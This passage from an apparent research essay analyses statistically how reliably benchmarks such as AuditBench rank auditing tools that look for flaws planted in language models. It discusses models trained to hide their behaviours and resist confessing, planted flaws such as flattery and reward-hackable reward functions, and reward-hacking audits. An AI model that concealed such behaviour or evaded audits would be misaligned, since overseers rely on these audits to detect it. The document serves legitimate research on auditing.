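| 56 | 4 | 0.0008 | 0.0009 | 0.85 |
| 224 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0009 | 0.90 |

(With t² included, the assumed variances slightly exceed the limit of 0.25 for yes-or-no results. Lowering e² to 0.18 would fix this and raise each coefficient by less than 0.01.)

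Every row has the same total number of runs, so the noise from runs is the same too. Spreading the runs over more flaws reduces only the noise from the interaction, which is most of the noise with 14 flaws. Unlimited runs on the 14 flaws would raise reliability only to 0.76. Reaching 0.80 would take 23 flaws with 16 runs each, or 98 flaws with one run each.

A benchmark with a coefficient of 0.90 can still fail to separate some pairs of tools. With 224 flaws and one run on each, the standard error of the gap between two tools is 4.7 points, so the true gap would have to be about 13 points for the benchmark to detect it with 80% power. The coefficient is high because many of the assumed tools are further apart than that. If their true averages had a standard deviation of only 3 points, the same benchmark would have a reliability of 0.45.

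Anand saw something similar when comparing chatbots graded by language models. Among ten current frontier models, differences between systems accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variation in scores on three of the four sets of questions. A benchmark of planted flaws could likewise become less reliable over the years, even if its flaws stay the same, because developers stop submitting bad tools.

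### A limit that more flaws cannot lift

The decision study assumed that a tool's advantage doesn't depend on how the flaws were planted. Let m² be the tool-by-training-method variance, which is how much the tools' relative success changes from one training method to another, and let k be the number of training methods. Reliability is then

t² / (t² + m²/k + s²/n + e²/(nr))

Adding flaws shrinks the last two terms but not m²/k. If m² is 0.005 and the benchmark has one training method, reliability cannot exceed 0.010/0.015, or 0.67, however many flaws the makers add. With four training methods, the limit is 0.89.

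A small collection of flaws planted by several methods can rank tools more reliably than a much larger one planted by a single method. With 224 flaws, all planted by one method, and one run on each, reliability would be 0.62. With 16 flaws, four planted by each of four methods, and 14 runs on each, it would be 0.67. Both designs use 224 runs per tool, but the flaws in the smaller collection don't all share one planting method's bias toward particular tools.

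The value of 0.005 is another assumption. It means that the gap between two tools under any one training method typically differs from their average gap by about 10 points. The best tool's lead over chat differed by more than 40 points between AuditBench's easiest and hardest groups of models, so the true variance could well be higher. If it were 0.010, the limit would be 0.50 with one training method and 0.80 with four.

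### Why more tasks barely help some agent benchmarks

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated limits of this kind from real results. Their main dataset contains 29,923 attempts by AI agents at tasks such as repairing software, searching the web and serving airline customers, drawn from nine benchmarks. Each agent combines a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions. The data cover 54 models and 13 scaffolds, with two or three scaffolds per benchmark.

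They calculated one coefficient for ranking complete systems and another for ranking the underlying models. A company choosing a finished product can use the first, because it doesn't matter to the company whether a high score comes from the model, the scaffold or an unusually good match between them. Someone comparing models needs the second, which reflects whether differences between models persist when the scaffold changes.

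| Benchmark | Tasks | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models | Models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
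| GAIA | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

All nine benchmarks rank systems reliably, but only two reach a coefficient of 0.80 for ranking models. The number of tasks explains little of the difference, since Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks and the lowest coefficient for models, while CORE-Bench Hard has 45 and the highest. Even unlimited tasks would raise reliability for models by at most about 0.10, for the same reason as with a single training method. Every new task repeats the advantage that a model gets from a scaffold that suits it, and two or three scaffolds are too few to average that advantage out.

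Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks helps much more. Hardy and colleagues estimate that this would raise the reliability of a ranking meant to cover many kinds of agent task from about 0.44 to 0.75. Their published estimates roughly explain the gain. They imply a variance of 0.608 for lasting differences between models, 0.270 for how well a model suits a benchmark, 0.130 for how well it suits a scaffold, and 0.303 for the particular combination of model, benchmark and scaffold. With one benchmark, one scaffold and unlimited tasks, reliability would be 0.46. Using nine benchmarks divides the 0.270 and the 0.303 by nine, which raises reliability to 0.76. The scaffold variance of 0.130 doesn't shrink, so with one scaffold, even unlimited benchmarks could not raise reliability above 0.82.

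Some benchmarks are more useful to add than others. When Hardy and colleagues removed one benchmark at a time, removing CORE-Bench Hard lowered reliability the most, because it separates the models best. Adding a benchmark on which all models perform about equally would increase variety but add little information.

They also checked whether their adjusted model ranking, which tries to remove the influence of particular scaffolds and benchmarks, agrees better with outside results than a simple average does. On four other agent benchmarks, the adjusted ranking had an average rank correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for the simple average. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because each comparison included only 6 to 20 models and none showed a statistically clear difference.

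The individual coefficients are not precise to three decimal places. USACO has 13 models but only 14 combinations of model and scaffold, so only one model was tried with both scaffolds. Those results therefore provide almost no evidence of how much the scaffold affects the ranking, and the estimate relies heavily on the statistical model's assumptions. A related measure, the expected agreement between two scaffolds' rankings of the same models, had a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577 on Online-Mind2Web. The coefficients are also on a log-odds scale, which stretches differences between success rates near 0% or 100%, so they are not directly comparable with those in the running example.

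### How far this carries over to auditing tools

Hardy and colleagues ranked language models, not auditing tools, so their coefficients are not estimates for any benchmark of planted flaws. But the same algebra applies. If a benchmark has only a few examples of something that changes how the tools rank, adding more of something else cannot make up for it.

Their finding that more tasks barely help probably doesn't apply to a benchmark as small as AuditBench. Most of their benchmarks have at least 50 tasks, so the choice of tasks was already a minor source of noise. With the running example's values and an m² of 0.005, AuditBench's reliability would be 0.81 if all 56 models counted as independent flaws, and 0.68 if each tool's fit to a behaviour were the same in all four models that have it. Adding unlimited new behaviours with the same four training methods would raise reliability to 0.89,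 a gain of between 0.07 and 0.21. The finding fits *Pando* better, because that benchmark already has hundreds of models and all their flaws are of one kind.

The investigator agent plays much the same role in an audit as a scaffold in these agent benchmarks. A company that always uses the same agent can rank combinations of tool and agent, and should count a good match as a real advantage. A researcher who says that one tool is better than another makes a broader claim, because other people will use the tool with other agents.

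AuditBench's use of a single investigator agent further limits that broader claim. If the tool-by-agent variance were also 0.005, the limit for ranking tools with one agent and four training methods would fall from 0.89 to 0.62. Testing the same tools with a second and third agent would raise the limit.

The language model that marks the agent's guesses could also limit reliability. Anand found that with a single judge, the reliability of scores on MT-Bench, a set of questions for chatbots, could not pass 0.60 however many questions were added. That estimate assumed the judge was picked at random from a group of nine, one of which was deliberately weak. With only the six current models in the group, the limit was 0.80. Changing how judges score can also raise the limit. When they chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each from 0 to 5, it was 0.99, although a system won 8.6 percentage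 points more often when its answer came first.

Human judges can be just as influential. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated emojis that language models had chosen to match sentences. Claude 3 Haiku came first, fourth or last depending on which person's ratings the researchers left out. The models differed very little in that study, which makes any ranking fragile. A judge in an auditing benchmark also has the easier task of comparing a guess with a known answer, so its limit is probably higher than for scores of chatbot replies.

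### More repeats or more ways of asking

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) reports a decision study on a different topic, AI models' preferences about what happens to them. Hung examined how much the models' answers depend on the form of the question. The study asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing memory between conversations, in five formats with five repeats. In one format, the model chose between two outcomes. In another, it said how much of one outcome it would trade for another.

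Here the coefficient measures how well the design captures what is distinctive about each model's preferences across the 15 outcomes, not whether one model scores higher than another. With five formats and five repeats, it was 0.348. Doubling the repeats would raise it to 0.378, while doubling the formats would raise it to 0.516 with the same total number of answers. Unlimited repeats of the five formats would raise it only to about 0.42. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats.

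The figure of 38 assumes that new formats would differ from one another as much as the five existing formats do on average. But some of those five were nearly duplicates. Choosing between two outcomes correlated at 0.99 with predicting that choice, and two formats that raised the stakes step by step correlated at 0.86. Another format like these would add much less than the formula predicts. The estimate also comes from only five models, because the other three gave too many unusable answers. Claude, one of the three excluded, refused in 18.4% of its responses.

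AuditBench's four training methods can also be grouped by whether the model learned from transcripts or documents. If the tools' relative success depended only on that difference, the benchmark would effectively have two training methods, and the limit would be 0.80 instead of 0.89. Adding a fifth method that trained models on slightly different documents would hardly raise the limit.

### A coefficient from a handful of tools

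The reliability coefficient depends on t², and each tool provides only one example of how far tools are from the average. Thousands of runs can measure a tool's distance from the average precisely, but they don't add another example.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) scored 60,112 answers from six language models on four safety benchmarks, with direct prompting and with three scaffolds. One model lacked results on one benchmark, so the main reliability analysis used the other five models. It estimated how well the models would keep their relative positions on a combined safety score if the scaffolds and benchmarks changed. The reliability coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so the combined score might be almost worthless or quite good.

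Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave very different estimates. Leaving out the benchmark for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) raised the coefficient to 0.58. A method that could include all six models gave 0.37, and using the data before exclusions gave 0.00. Gringras projected that eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks would raise the main estimate to 0.51. That projection relies on the same five models, so the larger design's coefficient might be much higher or lower.

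The models' order seems to depend on the test. In the reliability analysis, about 59% of the random variation came from differences in how well models suited particular benchmarks. Scaffolds also mattered in some cases. With a scaffold that splits a question into parts, Claude Opus 4.6 became 16.8 points less safe on the sycophancy benchmark, while Llama 4 became 18.8 points safer. But five models are too few to show how much of a general ranking remains after allowing for such differences.

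An auditing benchmark with 13 tools would estimate reliability more precisely than one with five, but the estimate would still be rough. Suppose the data from the design with 14 flaws and 16 runs on each gave exactly the expected reliability of 0.71. Even if the noise variances were known perfectly and the tools' averages were normally distributed, the 95% interval would run from about 0.43 to 0.89 with 13 tools, and from 0.19 to 0.96 with five.

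The standard error of a gap between two tools doesn't have this problem, because its formula doesn't contain t². In Anand's study, the smallest detectable difference was uncertain by only about 7% either way, far less than the spread between systems. With few tools, benchmark makers can therefore be much more confident about which gaps they could detect than about how reliable the whole ranking is. They could also publish the coefficient, but it would be misleading without an interval.

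### Fixed lists and samples

All these coefficients treat the flaws as a sample from a larger population. If the flaws in the benchmark are the only ones that matter, a tool's fit to them is no longer noise. Reliability is then

(t² + s²/n) / (t² + s²/n + e²/(nr))

For 14 flaws with 16 runs on each, this gives a reliability of 0.94 instead of 0.71. The data and the tools' averages are the same, and only the claim has changed. Extra runs also help more, because random variation between runs is now the only noise. Reliability would be 0.48 with one run per flaw, and enough runs could bring it arbitrarily close to 1.

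The same choice applies to training methods. A benchmark with 224 flaws, one training method and one run per flaw has a reliability of 0.62 if its ranking is meant to apply to other training methods, but 0.93 if it is meant to apply only to flaws planted by that method. *Beyond classical metrics*, which applies G-theory to measurements of brain activity and other bodily signals, makes the general point that a reliability figure has meaning only for a stated range of conditions.

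A fixed list of behaviours can be the right choice for a company that must check for particular ones before releasing a model, but the company needs to decide whether the target models are fixed too. If flattery is on the list, the company presumably wants to catch any model that flatters users, and the benchmark contains only one or a few such models. The behaviours may then be fixed while the models are still a sample. Treating the models as fixed would make the ranking look more reliable than it is for the company's purpose.

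Treating flaws as a sample is also an assumption, because benchmark makers rarely draw them at random. In *Pando*, a program generated the decision rules at random, so results from 240 models are a sound basis for predicting how the tools would do on further rules from the same program. Sheshadri and colleagues chose AuditBench's 14 behaviours themselves, and there is no list of all possible hidden behaviours to draw from. AuditBench's coefficient would apply to other behaviours researchers might choose in a similar way, which may not resemble flaws that arise by accident in commercial models.

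## How often rankings change when a test is resampled or repaired

In the running example, a benchmark with 14 flaws and 16 runs on each has a reliability of 0.71, so it would put about 18% of pairs of tools in the wrong order. Those errors all come from chance in the selection of flaws and runs. Mistakes in the target models, the agent's instructions or the scoring can also change a ranking, and adding more flaws of the same kind does not correct these mistakes.

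### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings of the same tools agree. It is the number of pairs of tools that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, exactly reversed rankings have −1, and unrelated rankings are usually near 0. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in opposite orders is (1 − tau)/2.

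On the invented benchmark of five flaws, the activation reader ranked first, prefill second and chat third. With a different fifth flaw, prefill ranked first, chat second and the activation reader third. Prefill ranks above chat in both versions, but the order of the other two pairs reverses, so tau is (1 − 2)/3, or about −0.33.

Tau gives every pair of tools the same weight, so it can stay high even when the top-ranked tool changes. Among thirteen tools, swapping the best two lowers tau from 1 to 0.97, the same as swapping the worst two.

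### From reliability to pairs in the wrong order

The reliability coefficient R can be converted into a rate of ranking errors. Suppose someone picks two tools at random. The measured gap between them is their true gap plus noise, and the correlation between the measured gap and the true gap is √R. The benchmark puts the two tools in the wrong order when these gaps have opposite signs. For two normally distributed quantities with an average of zero and a correlation of ρ, the probability of opposite signs is arccos(ρ)/π, with the angle in radians. The chance of misordering a random pair is therefore

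arccos(√R)/π

This gives 50% when R is 0, which is no better than tossing a coin, and 0% when R is 1.

The same rule gives the probability that two separate benchmarks of the same design put a random pair of methods in opposite orders. Both benchmarks' measured gaps contain noise, so the correlation between them is R instead of √R, and the probability is arccos(R)/π. The table uses the running example's variances and assumes 16 runs per flaw.

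| Reliability | Flaws needed | Pairs in the wrong order | Pairs on which two such benchmarks disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 14 | 18% | 25% |
| 0.80 | 23 | 15% | 20% |
| 0.90 | 52 | 10% | 14% |
| 0.976 | 230 | 5% | 7% |

The usual reliability target of 0.80 still leaves about one pair in seven in the wrong order. Ordering 95% of pairs correctly takes about 230 flaws, or nearly 1,000 if there is only one run on each flaw. Once the error rate is fairly low, halving it takes about four times as many flaws. Even at 95%, a ranking of thirteen tools would have, on average, about four of its 78 pairs in the wrong order.

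Most ranking errors involve tools that are nearly equal. With 14 flaws and 16 runs per flaw, a test would put two tools in the wrong order 37% of the time if their true success rates differed by 3 percentage points, 13% of the time if they differed by 10, and about 1% of the time if they differed by 20.

These figures assume that the tools' true averages and the noise are normally distributed, that every tool's average is equally noisy, and that the flaws are independent. They also depend on the assumed spread of 10 points between tools. If one tool were much better than a group of nearly equal ones, the benchmark would usually identify the best tool but put many of the others in the wrong order.

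The table also leaves out differences between training methods. If the tool-by-training-method variance is 0.005, as assumed earlier, then even with unlimited flaws a benchmark would misorder about 20% of pairs using one training method and about 11% using four.

### Resampling whole behaviours

Benchmark makers can use the bootstrap to estimate how unstable a ranking is from their own results, without assuming any variances. The bootstrap treats the observed flaws as a stand-in for the wider population and repeatedly draws new sets from them. For a benchmark like AuditBench, it works as follows.

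1. Make a table with one row for each of the 14 behaviours. Each row holds all the results for that behaviour, which is 832 runs for four models, thirteen tools and 16 attempts.
2. Draw 14 rows at random, putting each row back before the next draw. Some behaviours will appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Recalculate every tool's average from the drawn rows and rank the tools.
4. Repeat the draw many times, for example 10,000.
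5. For each tool, sort the ranks it received and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. What remains is a 95% interval for its rank. The share of draws in which the tool came first estimates its chance of winning.

The five-flaw table has only 3,125 possible draws, all equally likely, so every one can be worked out. The activation reader comes first in 47% of them, prefill in 25% and chat in 6%, and two tools tie for first in the other 22%. The activation reader also comes last, without a tie, in 19% of the draws. All three tools have a rank interval from first to third, so the benchmark provides almost no information about their order.

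Resampling whole behaviours matters because models that share a behaviour are not independent. Resampling the 56 models individually would treat them as independent, which would usually make the intervals too narrow.

Resampling also needs to keep all the tools' results on a behaviour together. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) shows why for tests that compare a model's answers to original and edited questions. Resampling the originals and the edits separately breaks the link between each question and its edited version, which makes the confidence intervals too wide. For auditing tools, separate resampling can make the intervals too wide or too narrow, depending on whether the tools tend to succeed on the same flaws. They usually do if some flaws are easy for every tool, but they don't in the five-flaw table, so separate resampling would make the gap between chat and the activation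 reader look too certain.

A 47% chance of winning means that the activation reader would win 47% of new benchmarks if the five flaws represented the whole population perfectly. It isn't the probability that this tool is really the best, because every draw comes from the same five flaws, which may happen to favor it.

Small samples also make the intervals too narrow. With five flaws, resampled averages vary about 11% less than they should, and with 14, about 4% less. Resampling also can't add kinds of behaviour that the benchmark lacks. Every row includes the same four training methods, so the interval applies only to those methods.

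In AuditBench's published averages, the leading tool, scaffolded text completion, is 4.8 points ahead of the second, scaffolded user sampling. If that were the true gap and the variances matched those in the running example, the two tools would swap places in roughly 14% of new benchmarks when all 56 models are counted as independent, and roughly 28% when only the 14 behaviours are.

### Experiments with search engines

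Researchers who evaluate search engines studied this problem long before anyone audited language models. They compare systems on a set of topics, each describing something a user wants to know, and people judge which documents are relevant to each topic. Topics are the equivalent of planted flaws, because some systems do well on topics where others do badly.

In *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability* (2000), Chris Buckley and Ellen Voorhees compared search methods on many differently worded queries for the same 50 topics and counted how often a comparison of two methods contradicted the usual result. Their results supported the rule of thumb that an experiment needs at least 25 topics and preferably 50. Scoring methods by the number of relevant documents among the first 30 results produced about twice as many contradictions as average precision, which takes account of where every relevant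 document appears in the list. The choice of score also mattered in *Pando*, which used planted rules. Scoring the fields that an auditor identified separated the tools better than scoring the auditor's predictions.

*The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error* (Voorhees and Buckley, 2002) tested how often rankings of search systems change with new topics, rather than with reworded queries. It used results from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations organized by NIST. Voorhees and Buckley compared the same two systems on two sets of topics with none in common and recorded whether the better system changed. They had about 50 topics available at a time, so they tested sets of up to 25 directly and extrapolated the trend to larger sets. Reversals were more common than they had expected. With 50 topics, one system had to lead by about 0.05 in average precision, on a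 scale from 0 to 1, before the risk of a reversal fell to about 5%.

Makers of auditing benchmarks could run the same experiment by splitting their set of flaws in half. Fourteen flaws can form two groups of seven in 1,716 ways. Under the running example's assumptions, the two halves would put about 31% of pairs of tools in opposite orders, compared with 25% for two full benchmarks of 14 flaws. A much higher rate would suggest that the tools perform more similarly, or that their performance depends more on the flaw, than the example assumes. The 1,716 splits all reuse the same 14 flaws, so they provide much less evidence than 1,716 independent splits would.

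The results for search systems don't show how many flaws an auditing benchmark needs. The 0.05 threshold depends on how search systems vary from topic to topic, and average precision is a graded score, while AuditBench records only success or failure. But the design directly tests whether a ranking holds up on new cases, and it doesn't require normal distributions.

### AuditBench before and after its repair

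After building AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found an error that affected many of its models. They found it by using a language model to scan 11,060 investigation transcripts for strange behaviour that nobody had planted. In 2,240 of the transcripts (about 20%), the target model finished its answer and then wrote a reply from the user. All but five of these came from models trained with KTO, which uses confessions as examples of what the model should avoid.

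On average, 11.2% of the KTO training pairs mistakenly had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been, so the models learned to write the user's side of the conversation. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran all the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the rate of invented user messages fell from 66.3% to 0.6% on a test of 20 prompts with 200 replies to each, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

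This error could have favoured some tools over others. User sampling relies on the target model writing the user's next message. Faulty models sometimes did this in ordinary chat, so the default agent may have received some of the same information from ordinary chat alone. Half of the benchmark's models had KTO training, enough for such an effect to matter.

However, the published figures don't show a change in order. In March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that the best tools were scaffolded user sampling and scaffolded text completion, both with success rates above 50%, and that the default agent succeeded about 37% of the time. The same two tools lead in the current results, and the default agent's rate is 35.5%.

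The comparison also mixes the repair with other changes. In the March version, the agent had instructions to try every tool. Its current instructions are not to use a tool just because it exists, and to test each suspicion against similar prompts that should not trigger the behaviour. Either change could help some tools more than others. Isolating the effect of the repair would require running the same agent on both the faulty and the corrected KTO models, which takes 5,824 runs for each set.

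Some results changed even on models that didn't need repair. One of these is the model sceptical of AI regulation, in the variant trained on documents and with SFT. An agent with a sparse autoencoder found its flaw in 3 of 16 runs in March and in 8 of 16 in the current version. Luck alone would produce a difference at least this large about 13% of the time, so the new instructions may have had no effect here. A change this large shows how unreliable a single case study with 16 runs can be.

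Repairs can also introduce errors. Li and colleagues tested whether small edits to questions changed the scores of two language models on five safety benchmarks. For some edits, the scoring program never received the edited text, so the edits seemed to have no effect. Their replacement scorer looked only at the model's most probable next words. When these included none of the permitted answers, it gave every answer the same score, and the edits again seemed to have no effect. The final numbers looked normal, and the team noticed the mistake only by inspecting the underlying probabilities.

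Sheshadri and colleagues ran further checks after their own repair and found that three retrained models kept 95.4% of the original model's performance on instruction-following tests. The models' answers sometimes included made-up facts or went off topic, which the researchers consider a normal side effect of this kind of training. An auditor could still mistake this behavior for the planted flaw, and the researchers say their checks can't rule out subtler problems.

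### Checking that the flaw is there

All 56 AuditBench models passed a fairly lenient check that they had their planted flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each model on 50 scenarios designed to bring out its flaw, and a language model scored the replies from 1 to 10. A model passed if its average score was higher than the original Llama model's, so showing the flaw slightly more often or more strongly was enough.

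Kane and colleagues applied a stricter test to 13 of the smaller Qwen models, which had learned their behaviours from transcripts and then undergone KTO training. They needed clear examples for testing their detection method, so they set two requirements in advance. A model had to show its behaviour in more than 50% of replies to prompts that should trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than the original Qwen model, with the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference above 20 percentage points.

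The six models that failed were supposed to flatter users, defer to them, promote themselves, favour Russia's interests, insert messages about AI welfare into training data, or write reward functions that an AI could exploit. A model can fail even if it shows the intended behaviour. For example, if the original model already flatters people in most replies, a model trained to flatter them more could miss the second requirement.

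Those two kinds of failure affect a ranking differently. If nearly half the flaws in a benchmark of 14 were missing, it would have about as much power as one with seven or eight. At that failure rate, detecting a 10-point gap in the running example would take about 170 planted flaws instead of 91. If the original model already has the behaviour, an agent that reports it gets credit even though it could have reported the same thing about the original model.

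The result doesn't apply directly to AuditBench's ranking of tools, which uses the larger Llama models. But an equally strict test would be worth running on those models, because it needs no investigator agent and takes little compute compared with thousands of audits.

Benchmark makers should decide which flaws to exclude before they see the tools' scores, as Kane and colleagues did with their own method. Someone who chose exclusions afterwards could look harder for problems in flaws that a favourite tool had missed, and so change the winner without intending to.

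A benchmark also needs to check that its target models conceal their behaviour. Before they were trained not to confess, AuditBench's transcript-trained models admitted their behaviour on about 9% of test prompts and its document-trained models on about 51%. According to the March account, KTO training reduced these rates to about 1% and 2%. Without this training, a benchmark would partly measure which tools involve asking the target model a direct question.

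### The context an auditor receives

An automated auditor can get very different results when its instructions or background material change. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) studied this with Petri, which uses one language model to set up situations that might make another misbehave. They tested three kinds of misbehaviour in coding tasks, using four combinations of auditor and target model. Three other models scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared, and most conditions had 20 conversations.

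The researchers gave some auditors a real codebase to draw on. This lowered the average score for reward hacking, which here means cheating on impossible coding tasks, from 4.8 to 1.3 in one combination and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another, which reversed their order. The other two combinations hardly ever produced reward hacking, with or without the codebase, so their scores had no room to fall.

Other auditors received transcripts of the target model taking a related test. Reward-hacking scores rose in all four combinations, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. The transcripts were probably not the main reason, since supplying only the abstract of the paper describing the test produced most of the same increase. The abstract may have helped by explaining how to set up a task that invites cheating.

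Neither resource consistently affected sycophancy or compliance with harmful instructions. In a different reward-hacking scenario, a set of codebases again lowered scores in three of the four combinations, but transcripts no longer raised them. It would therefore be hard to predict from one experiment how a change of context will affect the results of another.

Slater and colleagues measured how much misbehaviour an auditor provoked, not whether an agent identified a planted flaw, so their results don't show how much AuditBench's ranking would change. But one of AuditBench's tools is a set of transcripts that Petri produced from its standard scenarios. A low score for that tool is evidence against this setup and only weak evidence against Petri in general. Judging Petri more broadly would require testing several setups, just as AuditBench uses several training methods.

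When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor, the provider's safety system refused requests in the study's tests of harmful compliance, but only when the auditor had no codebase. The researchers excluded this auditor from that analysis. An auditing benchmark that counted such refusals as failures would penalize a tool for triggering a filter, even if the tool was good at finding flaws.

### How scoring errors shrink the gap

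The language model that judges the agent's guesses in AuditBench can make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of truly successful runs that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of failed runs that it rejects. If a tool's true success rate is p, the rate that the judge reports is

sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Suppose a judge has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. A tool with a true success rate of 60% scores 58%, and one with a true rate of 50% scores 50%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8. The judge's errors multiply every gap by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.8 here.

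If the variance stays the same, detecting this smaller gap takes about 1.6 times as many flaws (1/0.8²). In the running example, detecting a true gap of 10 points with 16 runs per flaw would take about 142 flaws instead of 91. Dividing the measured gap by 0.8 recovers its true size on average, but it also increases the standard error, so the benchmark gains no power.

The variance may change, though. If the judge makes independent mistakes on every run, repeated runs average most of them out. These mistakes also shrink the differences between flaws, which removes some of the noise along with some of the signal. In that case, the benchmark would need only about 104 flaws with 16 runs on each. The factor is still about 1.6 with a single run per flaw, or with 16 runs if the judge's mistakes are consistent, for example if it reverses every verdict on one flaw in ten.

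A specificity of 90% is not especially low for a test that allows ten guesses. If a judge wrongly accepts just 1% of incorrect guesses, and these mistakes are independent, it will accept at least one of ten incorrect guesses about 10% of the time. Sheshadri and colleagues tell their judge that vague or general guesses are not enough, which should help. In Slater and colleagues' study, the three judges agreed only moderately about how strongly a behaviour appeared (between 0.63 and 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but rating strength is probably harder than comparing a guess with a known answer.

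So far the judge has treated all tools alike, but a judge that is more lenient with some tools can reverse their order. Suppose tool A succeeds in 50% of runs and tool B in 45%, and the judge accepts 90% of the successes from both. If it also accepts 5% of A's failures but 20% of B's, perhaps because B leads the agent to make broad guesses that sound plausible, A scores 47.5% and B scores 51.5%. Testing the tools on more flaws would then make the benchmark more likely to rank them in the wrong order.

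To measure these errors, people could mark a random sample of runs from each tool without knowing which tool produced them. About 220 truly successful runs would be enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 4 points, and estimating specificity equally well would take the same number of failed runs. Checking each of thirteen tools this precisely would take more than 5,700 marked runs, so a benchmark's makers might check only the tools they most want to compare.

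### Finding faulty items from the pattern of results

Some faults in a test leave a recognizable pattern in the scores. Better students are more likely to answer a sound exam question correctly, but if the answer key is wrong, they may be more likely to lose the mark.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this idea to look for wrong answer keys in seven benchmarks. They collected answers from 114 models to about 21,000 items and fitted a four-parameter logistic model. Besides the floor, difficulty and discrimination of the three-parameter model, it includes a ceiling, which is the chance that an extremely able model would match the official answer. The ceiling should be close to 100% for a sound item but can be close to zero for an item with a wrong key.

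Estimating the ceiling directly was unreliable because the calculation sometimes settled on a poor solution. Land and Bikel instead fitted each item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 100% and once with it fixed at zero, and compared how well the two versions fit the results. If the zero-ceiling version fits better, more able models tend to give the official answer less often.

Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong key, according to another language model that combined several strong models' assessments of each item. This figure may be somewhat too high, because disagreement between strong models and the official answer also makes an item look suspicious. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key, was correct for 91.5% of the top 200.

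For planted flaws, the equivalent warning sign would be a target model where generally poor tools succeed and generally good tools fail. The cause could be a wrong description of the behaviour, a different flaw introduced accidentally in training, or a judge that misinterprets the correct answer. But the pattern can also reflect a real difference between tools, as it does when Petri transcripts do well on deference to users.

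Thirteen tools are also too few for the method to work well. With the standard error of about 0.7 estimated earlier for AuditBench, a sound model with a true discrimination of 1 would appear to have negative discrimination, meaning that better tools do worse on it, about 8% of the time. Among 56 sound models, about four would look faulty by chance. That is few enough to check by hand, but a negative estimate is not a good enough reason to remove a model automatically.

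Items that every model gets wrong have no such pattern, because there are no successes to compare. Land and Bikel left these items out of the main fit and examined them separately, because the answer key is suspect when every model disagrees with it. A planted flaw that no tool finds is also worth examining separately. It may be very well hidden, but testing the target model on prompts that should trigger the behaviour can show whether the flaw is there.

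Errors in an answer key can also reveal that a model has learned the key. In Land and Bikel's study, one model trained to score other models' answers matched the official answer on 78% of the items they flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. They suspect that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers had tuned it too closely to them. AuditBench's behaviours are public, so future investigator agents could also learn the list. If an agent kept naming a listed behaviour in models that failed to show it, that would suggest it had learned the list.

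## Dividing a budget between flaws, runs and training methods

The makers of a benchmark can spend money on more flaws, more runs per flaw or more ways of planting flaws. The best choice depends on the claim they want to make and on variances that they can only learn from a pilot, so they could work in this order:

1. Write down the claim. A ranking of tools for 14 listed behaviours needs a different benchmark from a ranking for hidden behaviours in general.
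2. Choose the smallest gap between two tools that would change a decision.
3. Run a pilot with all the tools, on flaws from every kind and training method in the plan, with two or three runs per flaw.
4. Estimate the variances for runs, tool-by-flaw interaction and training methods.
5. Simulate several designs, including the planned test and any correction for multiple comparisons, and pick the cheapest one that detects the chosen gap 80% of the time.

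Two or three runs are enough for the pilot because they only have to separate luck from lasting differences. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 language models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Two or three runs on half the problems predicted how much repetition could help on the other half nearly as well as all five runs.

A pilot can also reveal an unexpected source of noise. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that the choice of judge caused 44% of the variance in the average score of one safety test. Using three judges and three prompts would halve the standard error at nine times the original cost. Using the same three judges with five prompts and eight repeats would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

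A pilot with only 14 flaws gives a very rough estimate of the interaction, so it is safer to plan for a larger one or to add flaws in batches. With an ordinary test, checking for significance after every batch makes false findings more likely, but *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) describes rankings whose error rate stays below a chosen limit however often they are checked.

### The best number of runs per flaw

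Let F be the cost of making a flaw, T the number of tools and C the cost of one run. If every tool makes r runs on each flaw, n flaws cost n(F + TCr). The variance of the gap between two tools is 2(s² + e²/r)/n, as in the sample-size formula. For a fixed budget, this variance is proportional to

(s² + e²/r) × (F + TCr) = s²F + e²TC + s²TCr + e²F/r

The first two terms on the right don't depend on r. The third grows with r and the fourth shrinks. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

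r = √(e²F / (s²TC))

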